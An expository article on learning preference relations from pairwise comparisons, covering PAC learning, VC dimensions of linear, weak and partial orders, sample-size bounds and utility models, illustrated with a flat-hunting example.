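# Preference learning from pairwise comparisons and the PAC learnability of preference relations

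## What does it mean to learn a preference from comparisons?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that predicts how a person would order a set of options. *Preference Learning* (Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, 2010) defines the task as learning to predict an order relation on a collection of objects from examples that reveal part of that relation. In much of the research, each example is a pairwise comparison, which records two options and which of them the person prefers. Shoppers produce such data when they click on one product and pass over the one beside it, as do laboratory subjects who choose between two gambles.

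Past answers help predict new ones only under some assumption about the preference. A researcher may assume just that the person has a ranking, or that the ranking comes from a numerical score for each option, or that it follows from a few rules about the options' properties. This assumption affects how many comparisons a learner needs before it can predict the rest, and how much computation the prediction takes. Machine-learning researchers, economists and specialists in logic-based artificial intelligence have all studied both quantities, largely with the same definitions.

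### Outcomes, features and orders

The options are usually called outcomes, and a feature is a property that an outcome has or lacks, or a number that describes it. For example, someone looking for a flat might care whether it is quiet (Q), is central (C) and has a balcony (B). Three yes-or-no features give 2³ = 8 possible flats, which form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. QC denotes the flat that is quiet and central but has no balcony, QCB the flat with all three features, and 0 the flat with none. *On Learning of Ceteris Paribus Preference Theories* (Sachdev, 2007) also describes outcomes as assignments of true or false to every feature.

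With N such features there are 2^N outcomes, so there are soon too many pairs to ask about them all. Ten features give 1,024 flats and 523,776 pairs, and twenty give about 550 billion pairs.

A preference relation is the set of ordered pairs (x, y) in which the person prefers x to y, written x ≻ y. The relation is a strict partial order if the person never prefers an outcome to itself and the relation is transitive, meaning that x ≻ y and y ≻ z imply x ≻ z. Such an order may leave some pairs uncompared. A weak order is a ranking with ties. The outcomes fall into ranked groups, and the person is indifferent between outcomes in the same group. A linear order is a ranking without ties, so for any two different outcomes the person prefers one to the other. Each row of the table applies one simple rule to the eight flats.

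| Kind of order | Rule | Pairs with a strict preference | Remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear order | Compare on quiet; if equal, on central; if still equal, on balcony | 28 | none |
| Weak order | Count the features present; more is better | 22 | 6 ties |
| Strict partial order | Prefer x to y only if x has every feature of y and at least one more | 19 | 9 uncompared |

An uncompared pair differs from a tie. In a weak order, ties carry over from pair to pair, so if Q tied with B and B tied with QC, Q would tie with QC. The absence of a comparison need not carry over in a partial order. Under the rule in the last row, Q and B are uncompared, and so are B and QC, but QC ranks strictly above Q because it has everything Q has and is also central.

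Real people do not always fit these definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a well-known case of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the unsweetened first cup to the very sweet last one. Indifference is then not transitive, so no weak order describes the drinker's preferences. Strict preferences can also form a cycle. Someone choosing between boxes of ornaments may prefer box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green one, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. The usual reply is that a person with cyclic preferences is irrational, since a dealer could charge them a small fee for each swap round the cycle indefinitely. That reply is about how people ought to choose, and data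 are needed to find out whether they actually choose that way.

Assuming transitivity is useful to a learner whether or not preferences ought to be transitive. If the flat-hunter prefers QC to QB and QB to CB, the learner can predict a preference for QC over CB without asking.

### Comparisons as labelled examples

Most of machine learning theory concerns classifiers, functions such as spam filters that take an object and output yes or no. We can apply this theory to preferences by treating a pair of outcomes as a single object and a preference relation as a classifier of pairs. Given (x, y), the classifier outputs 1 if x ≻ y and 0 if not. A pairwise comparison is then a labelled example, like an email that a user has marked as spam.

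Economists and logicians have both set the problem up this way. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, treat an experiment as a list of pairs, each labeled 1 if the subject chose the option listed first and 0 otherwise. They define a theory of choice as a class of preference relations, such as the class of all weak orders. In Sachdev's thesis, a preference theory is a set of rules about features, but these rules also define a function from ordered pairs of outcomes to 0 or 1.

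With a linear order, the answer for (y, x) is always the opposite of the answer for (x, y), so each of the 28 pairs of flats needs to be shown in only one arrangement. There are 2²⁸ ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, or about 268 million. Only 8! = 40,320 of them, roughly one in 6,700, come from a linear order. The rest all contain a cycle. Assuming a linear order therefore rules out nearly every possible pattern of answers, which makes prediction possible.

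A classifier of strict preference has to cover all 56 ordered pairs to allow for ties and uncompared pairs. It outputs 0 in both directions for a tie or an uncompared pair, so its output doesn't distinguish them. An experiment that forces the subject to pick one option hides both, because it records a choice even for these pairs.

### Probably approximately correct learning

No finite sample can guarantee a perfect prediction for every unseen pair. Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) proposed a weaker but attainable standard, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learning procedure must run in a feasible number of steps and, with high probability, return a good approximation to the target, whatever the distribution of the examples. Valiant used one parameter for both the error and the risk of failure. Later authors used ε for the error and δ for the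 risk of failure.

The definition of PAC learnability for preferences starts with a class H of preference relations that contains the person's true relation. A probability distribution D, unknown to the learner, produces pairs of outcomes. The learner receives m pairs drawn independently from D, each with the person's answer, and returns a hypothesis h that classifies pairs. The error of h is the probability that h gives the wrong answer for a fresh pair from D. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) expresses this as the weight that D puts on the pairs where h and the true relation disagree. The class H is PAC learnable if there is a learner and a number m(ε, δ) such that, for every relation in H, every distribution D and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, the learner, given at least m(ε, δ) comparisons, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis with error at most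 ε. The smallest sufficient m(ε, δ) is the sample complexity.

Both allowances are necessary. By bad luck, the sample may be one uninformative pair repeated, and δ covers that risk. Even a typical sample is likely to miss pairs that D rarely produces, and ε covers the mistakes on those.

The learner does not have to know D, but the test pairs must be drawn from the same D as the training sample. Suppose the flat-hunter uses a website where only 5 per cent of the pairs differ in the balcony alone. A hypothesis that is wrong about all of these pairs and right about the rest has an error of 0.05. It therefore counts as a success at ε = 0.1, even though it reverses the flat-hunter's preference about balconies.

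### How large a sample is enough

The basic bound on sample size can be proved in a few lines and applies to any consistent learner, meaning one that always returns a hypothesis from H that agrees with every example seen. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) states the bound in this form.

Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with the person on one random pair with probability less than 1 − ε. The pairs are independent, so it agrees on all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, and the probability that at least one of them survives all m comparisons is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, |H|e^(−εm). A consistent learner can go wrong only if some bad hypothesis has survived. To keep that risk below δ, set |H|e^(−εm)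 ≤ δ and solve for m:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner should be right on 90 per cent of new pairs in 95 per cent of attempts. For all 40,320 linear orders of the eight flats, ln|H| is 10.6 and the bound is 137 comparisons. Now suppose the learner knows that the person judges flats lexicographically, by the most important feature first and by the next only to break a tie, but doesn't know the order of importance or the preferred value of each feature. That leaves 3! × 2³ = 48 candidate orders, and 69 comparisons suffice.

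Both figures exceed the 28 pairs that exist. The bound has to hold for every distribution, and random draws can repeat the same pair, so it has no practical use on an example this small. It is more useful on larger sets. For all linear orders of the 1,024 flats with ten features, the same formula gives about 60,800 comparisons, less than an eighth of the available pairs. The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so squaring the number of hypotheses doubles just that term. Halving the allowed error ε doubles the whole bound.

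### Shattering and the VC dimension

Counting hypotheses cannot bound the sample size when there are infinitely many, as when a preference depends on real-valued weights for rent and floor area. It can also overestimate the sample needed when the class is finite. Blumer and colleagues give the example of functions that answer yes or no depending on whether a weighted sum of n binary variables passes a threshold. The logarithm of the number of these functions grows like n², which suggests a sample of that order, but a sample roughly proportional to n is enough.

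Learnability depends on how many different patterns of answers the class can produce on a given set of examples. A class shatters a set of pairs if it can produce every possible labelling of them. Linear orders shatter the two pairs {Q, C} and {QB, CB}, which have no flat in common, because some ranking fits any two answers. They do not shatter the three pairs formed by Q, C and B. Three answers allow 2³ = 8 labellings, but three flats have only 3! = 6 rankings, and the two missing labellings are the cycles. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class, usually written d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If it shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

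Basu and Echenique explain the idea through a dispute between a theorist and a sceptical journal editor. The theorist reports that a subject's choices in an experiment all agree with a theory. If the theory shatters the questionnaire, meaning that any possible answers would have agreed with it, the report is no evidence for the theory. The VC dimension is the length of the longest questionnaire that the theory shatters. It also measures the danger of overfitting, because a theory flexible enough to match any answers on a sample can still predict badly elsewhere.

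Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, subject to a mild technical condition. To see why the dimension must be finite, suppose the class shatters a set of d pairs, and let D pick among them with equal probability. After a learner is given the answers to m of these pairs, every combination of answers to the rest is still possible. Its prediction on each remaining pair is therefore wrong for half of the relations that fit the sample. Averaged over the possible relations, its error is at least (d − m)/(2d). With d = 1,000 and m = 100 that is 0.45, little better than the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin. If the VC dimension is infinite, the class shatters sets far larger than any given sample, so no sample size is sufficient.

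The proof of the other direction uses the fact that a class of VC dimension d can produce all 2^m labellings of m examples only when m is at most d. For larger m, the number of labellings grows no faster than a polynomial in m of degree d. The proof then follows an argument like the one for finite classes, but counts labellings instead of hypotheses. It shows that a consistent learner needs at most the larger of (4/ε)log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)log₂(13/ε) examples.

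The constants in that bound are larger than necessary. Linear orders of the eight flats have VC dimension 7, so with the same ε and δ as before, the formula gives 3,933 comparisons, whereas simple counting gave 137. Bounds from the VC dimension are useful for judging how the required sample grows as a problem gets larger, but they are poor estimates of how many questions a survey needs.

The number of examples needed for PAC learning is now known up to constant factors. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, showed that every learner needs at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. The upper bound for consistent learners had an extra factor of ln(1/ε) on the d term, and this gap remained for decades. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed it with an algorithm that attains the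 lower bound. The algorithm recursively builds many overlapping subsamples of the data, finds a consistent hypothesis for each, and predicts by majority vote. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, later proved that bagging, a much older and simpler method based on voting among hypotheses trained on random resamples of the data, reaches the same rate.

*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) points out that Hanneke's learner, which predicts by majority vote, is improper, meaning that its final prediction rule need not belong to the class. In a vote among the rankings Q ≻ C ≻ B, C ≻ B ≻ Q and B ≻ Q ≻ C, for example, two of the three put Q above C, two put C above B, and two put B above Q. The majority preference is cyclic even though each of the three rankings is transitive. A learner of this type may therefore predict individual choices at the best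 possible rate and still not return a ranking of the flats.

### Computation, choice of questions and imperfect fit

All these bounds concern the amount of data, and a class of preferences can meet that requirement even when no algorithm can find a consistent hypothesis in reasonable time. Valiant gave an example from cryptography. An encryption scheme with a 128-bit key defines at most 2¹²⁸ functions, so by the finite-class bound about 920 examples are enough to predict one bit of its output with 90 per cent accuracy. But if the scheme is secure, no feasible computation can use those examples to make the prediction. Blumer and colleagues stated the general condition for efficient learning when the learner must return a member of the class. As the number of features grows, the VC dimension must grow no faster than a polynomial, and some polynomial-time algorithm, possibly randomised, must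 find a hypothesis consistent with any sample.

The bounds also assume that the pairs arrive at random. In addition to random examples, Valiant's original framework had an "oracle" that the learner could ask about a case of its own choosing. Chase and Prasad make the same distinction for an economist studying a subject's choices, who may have to use whatever data come or may be free to ask the subject any question. Choosing the pairs can make a large difference. A learner that does so can sort all eight flats without error after 16 comparisons.

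So far we have assumed realizability, meaning that the person's true relation belongs to the class H. This assumption fails if, for example, the flat-hunter has cyclic tastes and H contains only rankings. Agnostic learning drops the assumption and requires only that the hypothesis have an error at most ε above that of the best member of H, however large that member's error may be. This takes a sample of order d/ε² instead of d/ε. Ignoring constants, that is ten times as many comparisons at ε = 0.1 and a hundred times as many at ε = 0.01.

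*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies an intermediate case that suits preferences well, in which the target lies outside the class but always gives the same answer to the same question. The person with the three boxes of ornaments fits this case if the cycle is stable. The required sample size then depends on the diameter K of the class, which is the largest number of examples on which two of its members disagree. For linear orders of the eight flats, K is 28, because a ranking and its reverse disagree on every pair. When K is finite, the required sample size grows roughly like K^(1/3)d^(2/3)/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that involve δ. The dependence on 1/ε² disappears because a learner can memorise the answers it has seen and rely on them, which it could not do if the person might answer differently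 next time.

### Utility and random choice

People often answer differently when they face the same comparison again, especially when the two options are close. Modeling this requires a measure of closeness, which an ordering alone does not provide, so researchers usually start from a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome so that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y). Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier distinguish two basic approaches to preference learning. One models the relation between pairs directly, and the other infers a hidden utility function and derives the relation from it.

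Such a function exists only if the preference is a weak order (a linear order is a weak order without ties). This condition is also sufficient when the set of outcomes is finite or countable, but not when it is uncountable. The standard counterexample is a lexicographic preference over pairs of real numbers. For a partial order, one can choose u so that x ≻ y implies u(x) > u(y), but u(x) > u(y) no longer implies x ≻ y.

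Giving a flat 4 points for being quiet, 2 for being central and 1 for having a balcony reproduces the linear order in the table, while giving 1 point for each feature reproduces the weak order. Using 400, 200 and 100 points would also reproduce the linear order, as would any other numbers that leave the flats in the same order. Utility in this sense is ordinal, so the size of a difference between two utilities has no meaning.

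A random utility model gives differences a meaning. Each time the person considers outcome x, its momentary value is a fixed score s(x) plus a random disturbance, and the person picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. If the scores are far apart, the disturbances rarely reverse the order; if they are close, reversals are common. The exact probabilities depend on the distribution of the disturbances. Normal distributions lead to a model associated with the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Independent disturbances that all follow the same Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, lead in its standard form to the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

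P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

If each feature of a flat adds 1 to its score, then QC scores 2 and B scores 1, and the person chooses QC over B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. For QCB against B, the difference is 2 and the probability is about 0.88. When two flats have equal scores, the person chooses each with probability 0.5. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Doubling every score keeps the ranking the same but raises the probability of choosing QC over B from 0.73 to 0.88. Answers that vary therefore give information about the strength of a preference that answers that never vary would not.

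They also set a minimum error rate. A classifier given the exact scores will always predict QC over B and will be wrong about 27 per cent of the time.

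## How many comparisons are needed if we assume only an ordering?

A learner that assumes only an ordering distinguishes the flats only by name. It cannot use the fact that QC and QCB differ only in a balcony, so it can infer the answer for an unseen pair only from the answers to other pairs and the rules of the ordering. The VC dimension then depends only on the number of outcomes, n, and the kind of order. The calculation uses a graph with a point for each outcome and a line for each pair in the sample. The shape of this graph determines whether orders of a given kind shatter the sample.

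### Preferences without transitivity

The weakest assumption is that the person prefers one outcome in every pair, though these preferences may form cycles. Such a relation is called a tournament. Every combination of answers is possible, so tournaments shatter the set of all pairs, and their VC dimension is n(n−1)/2. For the eight flats that is 28, and the answers for any 27 pairs give no information about the last one.

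The number stays the same if the person may also leave pairs uncompared. Nobody can strictly prefer both x to y and y to x, so no class of strict preferences shatters a sample that contains both (x, y) and (y, x). A shattered sample can therefore include each pair of outcomes in only one order.

### Rankings with and without ties

*An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2012) uses cycles to show that the VC dimension falls to n − 1 for linear orders. For example, a sample might contain the pairs Q–C, C–B, B–QB and QB–Q, which form a cycle. No ranking can prefer each flat to the next all the way round, so linear orders cannot shatter a sample whose graph contains a cycle. A graph on n points with no cycles has at most n − 1 lines, so every set of n pairs contains a cycle and cannot be shattered.

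Linear orders shatter every forest. The simplest case joins one flat, say 0, to each of the other seven. Whatever the seven answers are, placing the flats preferred to 0 above it and the rest below it gives a ranking that fits. The answers cannot form a cycle in any other forest either, because a forest has no cycles. A learner can then build a ranking by repeatedly removing an outcome that no remaining outcome beats and adding it to the end of the list.

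Weak orders, which allow ties, also have VC dimension n − 1, even though the eight flats have 545,835 weak orders and only 40,320 linear orders. The lower bound carries over because every linear order is a weak order. For the upper bound, the classifier outputs 0 for (y, x) when the person does not strictly prefer y to x, which in a weak order means that x is at least as good as y. If the sample contains a cycle, we can go round it in a direction that follows the listed order of at least one pair, labelling each pair 1 if it is listed in the direction of travel and 0 if it is listed the other way. Each outcome would then be at least as good as the next, and at least one would be strictly better, so an outcome would have to be better than itself. No weak order can therefore produce these labels.

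The number of outcomes can be large even when the underlying objects are few. *Semantic Sort* (2013), which gives the same proof for linear orders, presents a method for learning how closely related people judge words to be. Each outcome it ranks is a pair of words. A vocabulary of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, so the VC dimension of their rankings is 499,499.

### Partial orders

In a strict partial order, an answer of 0 does not imply that the other outcome is at least as good, because the person may be unable to compare the two. Suppose the flat-hunter prefers QB to C and CB to the outcome 0, but does not prefer QB to 0 or CB to C. No weak order allows this, because QB would be better than C, C at least as good as CB, CB better than 0, and 0 at least as good as QB. A partial order allows it, since the person may be unable to compare QB with 0 or CB with C. These four pairs form a cycle,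 so the argument that limited rankings to n − 1 fails here.

A triangle, meaning all three pairs among three outcomes, is still impossible to shatter. If the sample lists the pairs as (x, y), (y, z) and (z, x), answering 1 to all three creates a cycle of strict preferences. If it lists them as (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z), the answers 1, 1 and 0 violate transitivity. Any other way of listing them amounts to one of these two after renaming the outcomes.

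A shattered sample therefore has a graph without triangles. By Mantel's theorem (1907), such a graph on n points has at most n²/4 lines. To prove this, let e be the number of lines. Two points joined by a line have no neighbour in common, so their numbers of neighbours add up to at most n. Adding these sums over all the lines gives at most ne. A point with k neighbours contributes k for each of its k lines, so this total is also the sum of k² over all points. The average number of neighbours is 2e/n, so the sum of squares is at least n(2e/n)² = 4e²/n. Hence 4e²/n ≤ ne, and e ≤ n²/4.

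Partial orders attain this limit. Suppose we divide the outcomes into two halves and take every pair (x, y) with x in the first half and y in the second. In the flats example, this means asking, for each of the four flats with a balcony, whether the person prefers it to each of the four without. Any pattern of answers to these 16 questions is consistent with a partial order in which no two flats from the same half are comparable, because no chain x ≻ y ≻ z arises and so transitivity never applies. The VC dimension of strict partial orders is therefore ⌊n²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

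Duan, Ouyang and Wang (2024), in *VC-dimensions Between Partially Ordered Sets and Totally Ordered Sets*, obtained the same number, for n ≥ 4, in a related problem where the examples are complete rankings and the label records whether a ranking is compatible with the unknown partial order. They cite Kleitman and Rothschild's earlier result that n outcomes have roughly 2^(n²/4) partial orders. A class needs at least 2^d members to shatter d pairs, so partial orders cannot shatter many more pairs than those between the two halves.

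Allowing incomparability therefore raises the VC dimension from linear to quadratic in the number of outcomes. For a large set of outcomes, this dimension is about half what it would be without transitivity.

### The cost in features

With N yes-or-no features, n is 2^N. The table gives the VC dimension for three sizes of problem.

| Assumption | VC dimension | 3 features (8 outcomes) | 10 features (1,024 outcomes) | 20 features (1,048,576 outcomes) |
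|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | n(n−1)/2 | 28 | 523,776 | about 550 billion |
| Strict partial order | ⌊n²/4⌋ | 16 | 262,144 | about 275 billion |
| Linear or weak order | n − 1 | 7 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

Each new feature doubles the number of outcomes. It roughly doubles the VC dimension for rankings and quadruples it for partial orders.

These dimensions give a lower limit on the number of comparisons. Suppose D is uniform over d pairs that the class shatters. After m draws, a given pair is missing from the sample with probability about e^(−m/d). As in the earlier averaging argument, a guess about a missing pair is wrong half the time, so the expected error is about e^(−m/d)/2. The error falls to 10 per cent only when m reaches d ln 5, or about 1.6d. With ten features, that is about 1,650 comparisons for a ranking and 422,000 for a partial order.

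The finite-class bound gives an upper limit of about 60,800 random comparisons for rankings of 1,024 flats at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For partial orders of the same flats, the limit is about 1.8 million, more than three times the number of pairs, so asking about every pair once would take fewer comparisons.

Even if we assume a ranking, the number of comparisons needed becomes impractical as features are added. With twenty features, the finite-class bound for linear orders is about 135 million comparisons, which is a tiny fraction of the 550 billion pairs but more than any person could answer. The lower limit of 1.6d is about 1.7 million, which would take one person more than six months at one answer every ten seconds, day and night.

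A better analysis cannot remove this growth. *Learnability and rationality of choice* (Kalai, 2003) proves that a number of examples proportional to n is enough to learn the choices of someone who always picks the best option according to a fixed ranking, including choices from menus of more than two options. It also shows that this number is optimal among classes that are invariant under permutations of the outcomes, meaning that renaming the outcomes turns each member of the class into a member of the same class. An assumption that reduces the number of examples further has to treat some outcomes differently from others, for instance by using their features.

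### Cycles that remain cheap to learn

Tournaments need many comparisons because they allow every pattern of cycles. A class that allows only some cycles can need almost as few as rankings do. *On the learnability of majority rule* (Salant, 2007) studies committees that choose between two options by majority vote, where each member has a linear order. The same model describes one person who ranks flats separately on three criteria and, given two flats, picks the one that ranks higher on at least two. Such choices can be cyclic, as the earlier example of three rankings of Q, C and B showed.

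Three rankings can combine in at most (n!)³ ways, which triples the logarithm in the finite-class bound. The bound for 1,024 flats is then about 182,000 comparisons, roughly a third of all pairs. Salant proved a sharper result: for three members, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to n.

Larger committees require more comparisons. With r members, Salant's lower bound grows like rn, and the upper bound like n times the smaller of r² log r and r log n. Salant cites a theorem of McGarvey that a sufficiently large committee can produce any tournament, in which case the learner again has to ask about a constant fraction of all pairs. But if every decision has the support of at least a fraction 1/2 + γ of the members, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to n for any fixed γ, however many members there are. The number needed depends on how many different patterns of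 choice the assumption allows, and some classes with cycles allow far fewer than partial orders do.

### Infinitely many outcomes

All the VC dimensions in the table grow without limit as n grows, so an ordering alone is not enough for PAC learning on an infinite set of outcomes. Basu and Echenique show this for preferences over the real numbers that are rational in the economic sense, meaning complete and transitive.

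Suppose flats differ only in monthly rent, which can be any positive number, and we know nothing about how the person feels about rent. Take k pairs of rents in which no rent appears twice, such as (500, 501), (502, 503) and so on. Whatever the answers, a weak order with all the chosen rents in a top group and all other rents in a bottom group agrees with every answer. Weak orders therefore shatter k such pairs for every k, so their VC dimension is infinite. If D is uniform over a million such pairs and the learner has seen the answers to 1,000 of them, its average error is still at least 0.4995.

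Assuming that the person has a utility function does not help if the function can take any form. In this example, a utility of 1 for chosen rents and 0 for the others reproduces the answers. Requiring the function to be continuous does not help either, since a continuous function can take any values at a finite number of rents. Restricting rents to whole euros from 1 to 3,000 makes the class learnable in the formal sense, because it leaves finitely many outcomes. But rankings of these rents have VC dimension 2,999, and allowing cents would multiply that by about a hundred.

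Independent pairs are also the standard way to prove such impossibility results elsewhere. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) uses a family of independent pairs to show that a finite dimension of this kind is necessary in an AI alignment problem.

### When no ranking fits the answers

Ailon studies the agnostic case, in which a person gives a fixed answer to every pair but the answers may contain cycles. The learner must still return a linear order. The order's loss is the number of the n(n−1)/2 pairs on which it differs from the person's answers, and the learner tries to come close to the smallest loss that any order achieves.

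The learner can draw pairs uniformly at random and choose the order that disagrees with the fewest answers in the sample. This works if the error rate in the sample is close to the true error rate for every order at once. For a single order, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, states that the two rates differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding up this probability over all n! orders and requiring the total to be at most δ gives

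m ≥ (2/ε²)(ln(n!) + ln(2/δ)).

If every order's sample error is within ε/2 of its true error, the order with the lowest sample error has a true error at most ε above the lowest possible. Since ln(n!) grows like n log n, the sample has to grow like (n log n)/ε². Ailon states the result in terms of misordered pairs, with a random sample of order (n log n)/μ² being enough to come within μn² pairs of the smallest possible loss, provided that δ is not extremely small. There are about n²/2 pairs, so a difference of μn² pairs is a difference of about 2μ in the error rate.

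For 1,024 flats with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.2 million draws, which is twenty times as many as for a person who has a ranking and more than twice the number of pairs. With twenty features, it gives about 2.7 billion draws, or half a per cent of the number of pairs. Ben-David and colleagues' bound for answers that never change grows more slowly as ε shrinks. For rankings, it is roughly n^(4/3)/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and terms in δ.

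Computation is a more serious obstacle. When the answers fit some ranking, repeatedly removing an unbeaten outcome finds one quickly. Otherwise, the learner has to decide which answers to contradict. If each answer is drawn as an arrow from the preferred outcome to the other, contradicting as few answers as possible means finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard even if the learner has the answer to every pair, a result that Ailon credits to Alon (2006). No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

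For that complete case, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy found a polynomial-time algorithm in 2007 that comes within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest loss for any fixed ε, although its running time is exponential in 1/ε. The algorithm may also need to read the answers to nearly all pairs, which sampling is meant to avoid. With only a random sample of answers, the learner faces the general version of the problem, which Ailon says researchers consider much harder. The sample bound guarantees that the best-fitting order would predict well, but gives no practical way to find it.

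### Approximate prediction and exact recovery

An error of 10 per cent can leave a ranking badly wrong. In a ranking of 1,024 flats, it means about 52,400 reversed pairs if all pairs are equally likely. An inequality due to Diaconis and Graham, which Ailon uses, shows that the sum of the items' distances from their true positions is between one and two times the number of reversed pairs. The average flat is therefore between 51 and 102 places from its true position. The bound for random samples can guarantee that every flat is within a fixed number of places of its true position only if the number of comparisons is at least quadratic in the number of flats.

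Recovering the exact ranking is harder still. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes only the comparison between them, so a sample that omits any of the n − 1 neighbouring pairs is consistent with at least two rankings. A teacher who knows the ranking can show just those n − 1 pairs, and the rest follow by transitivity. But a learner who has to fix the questions in advance doesn't know which pairs are neighbours, so only asking about all n(n−1)/2 pairs guarantees the full ranking, as Gelles, Lotker and Mallmann-Trenn (2024) explain in *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using t-Comparators*.

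Choosing pairs at random is hardly better. A formula in Jamieson and Nowak (2011), *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, gives the probability that a random sample of pairs includes every pair in a required set. A random half of the 28 pairs of flats has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including all seven pairs that are neighbours in the ranking. Even 27 pairs have only a 75 per cent chance of determining the ranking, so a learner who wants to be 95 per cent sure has to ask about all 28. With 1,024 flats, the learner can leave out at most 26 of the 523,776 pairs and still be 95 per cent sure. By contrast, predicting 90 per cent of the answers took at most 60,800 comparisons.

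A middle course is for the learner to deduce most answers with certainty and leave the rest open. Gelles and colleagues cite a result of Bollobás and Rosenfeld that a number of comparisons proportional to n^(3/2) can settle all but a small fraction of the pairs. The constant of proportionality grows as that fraction shrinks.

For the wider classes, exact recovery still takes many comparisons, even with a helpful teacher or a free choice of questions. Salant shows that a three-member committee can produce any ranking with a single pair reversed. A teacher describing a committee that follows a ranking must therefore show every pair, since any pair left out might be the reversed one. For partial orders, Heitzig (2018), in *The asymptotic complexity of partial sorting*, let the learner choose each question based on earlier answers and allowed "neither" as an answer. Averaged over all partial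 orders on n outcomes, the best strategy still takes about n²/4 comparisons, or half of all pairs. When n is large, nearly all partial orders have three layers, with about half the outcomes in the middle and a quarter each at the top and bottom, and the learner has to ask about every pair of outcomes from adjacent layers. With four outcomes, the best strategy needs an average of 5.46 of the six possible comparisons.

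## How much does a utility function over features reduce the number?

A learner that knows only the names of the outcomes learns nothing about a new outcome until someone compares it with another. Features allow it to carry an answer from one pair to the next, provided it assumes something about how they combine. The simplest assumption is that each feature adds a fixed amount to utility. If m numbers φ₁(x), …, φ_m(x) describe the outcome x, then

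u(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x),

and the learner's task is to find the weights w₁, …, w_m.

### From pairs to difference vectors

Under this assumption, the person prefers x to y exactly when w · (φ(x) − φ(y)) > 0, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a given w, the answer depends only on the difference between the two lists of features. With the features in the order quiet, central, balcony, the difference between C and 0 is (0, 1, 0), and so is the difference between QCB and QB. Four pairs have this difference, so one answer settles all four. The 28 pairs of flats have only 13 different difference vectors, if we count a vector and its negative as one.

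For any fixed weights, the difference vectors with a positive weighted sum form a halfspace, the set of points on one side of a flat surface through the origin. Learning the preference is therefore the same as learning a halfspace, one of the oldest problems in machine learning. Expected utility in economics is also a weighted sum, with the probabilities of the prizes as features.

The VC dimension of this class is m. We can shatter m pairs by choosing, for each feature, a pair that differs only in that feature, because we can set the sign of each weight freely. No m + 1 pairs can be shattered. Their difference vectors v₁, …, v_(m+1) are linearly dependent in m dimensions, so some combination a₁v₁ + … + a_(m+1)v_(m+1) equals zero, with at least one positive coefficient. Suppose the answers are 1 for the vectors with positive coefficients and 0 for the rest. Then every term aᵢ(w · vᵢ) is at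 least zero and at least one is positive, so the terms cannot add up to zero, and no weights produce these answers. If the learner also knows that no weight is negative, the dimension falls to m − 1.

A utility function over yes-or-no features reduces the finite-class bound by a similar amount. The weights that make a given pair tie form a plane through the origin, and weights on the same side of every such plane give the same ranking. For three features, 13 planes divide the space into 96 regions, so weighted sums produce only 96 of the 40,320 rankings of the eight flats. Half of these are the lexicographic rankings. For N features there are (3^N − 1)/2 planes, and a standard formula gives an upper bound on the number of regions. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as before.

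| Features | VC dimension, any ranking | VC dimension, weighted sum | Sufficient comparisons, any ranking | Sufficient comparisons, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 137 | 76 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | about 60,800 | about 840 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | about 135 million | about 3,700 |

The assumption can also keep the VC dimension finite when there are infinitely many outcomes. If a flat's utility is a weighted sum of its rent and floor area, the VC dimension is 2, even though the class of all possible orderings of rents alone has infinite dimension.

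In return, the learner can't represent preferences in which features interact. Someone who wants a balcony only if the flat is quiet may prefer a quiet flat with a balcony to a quiet flat without one, but a noisy flat without a balcony to a noisy flat with one. No weights allow both preferences. The learner can add "quiet with a balcony" as a feature, which raises m. Adding every pair of ten features raises m from 10 to 55. Adding every combination of N features raises it to 2^N − 1, which is the VC dimension of rankings with no assumption about features.

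### Four comparisons

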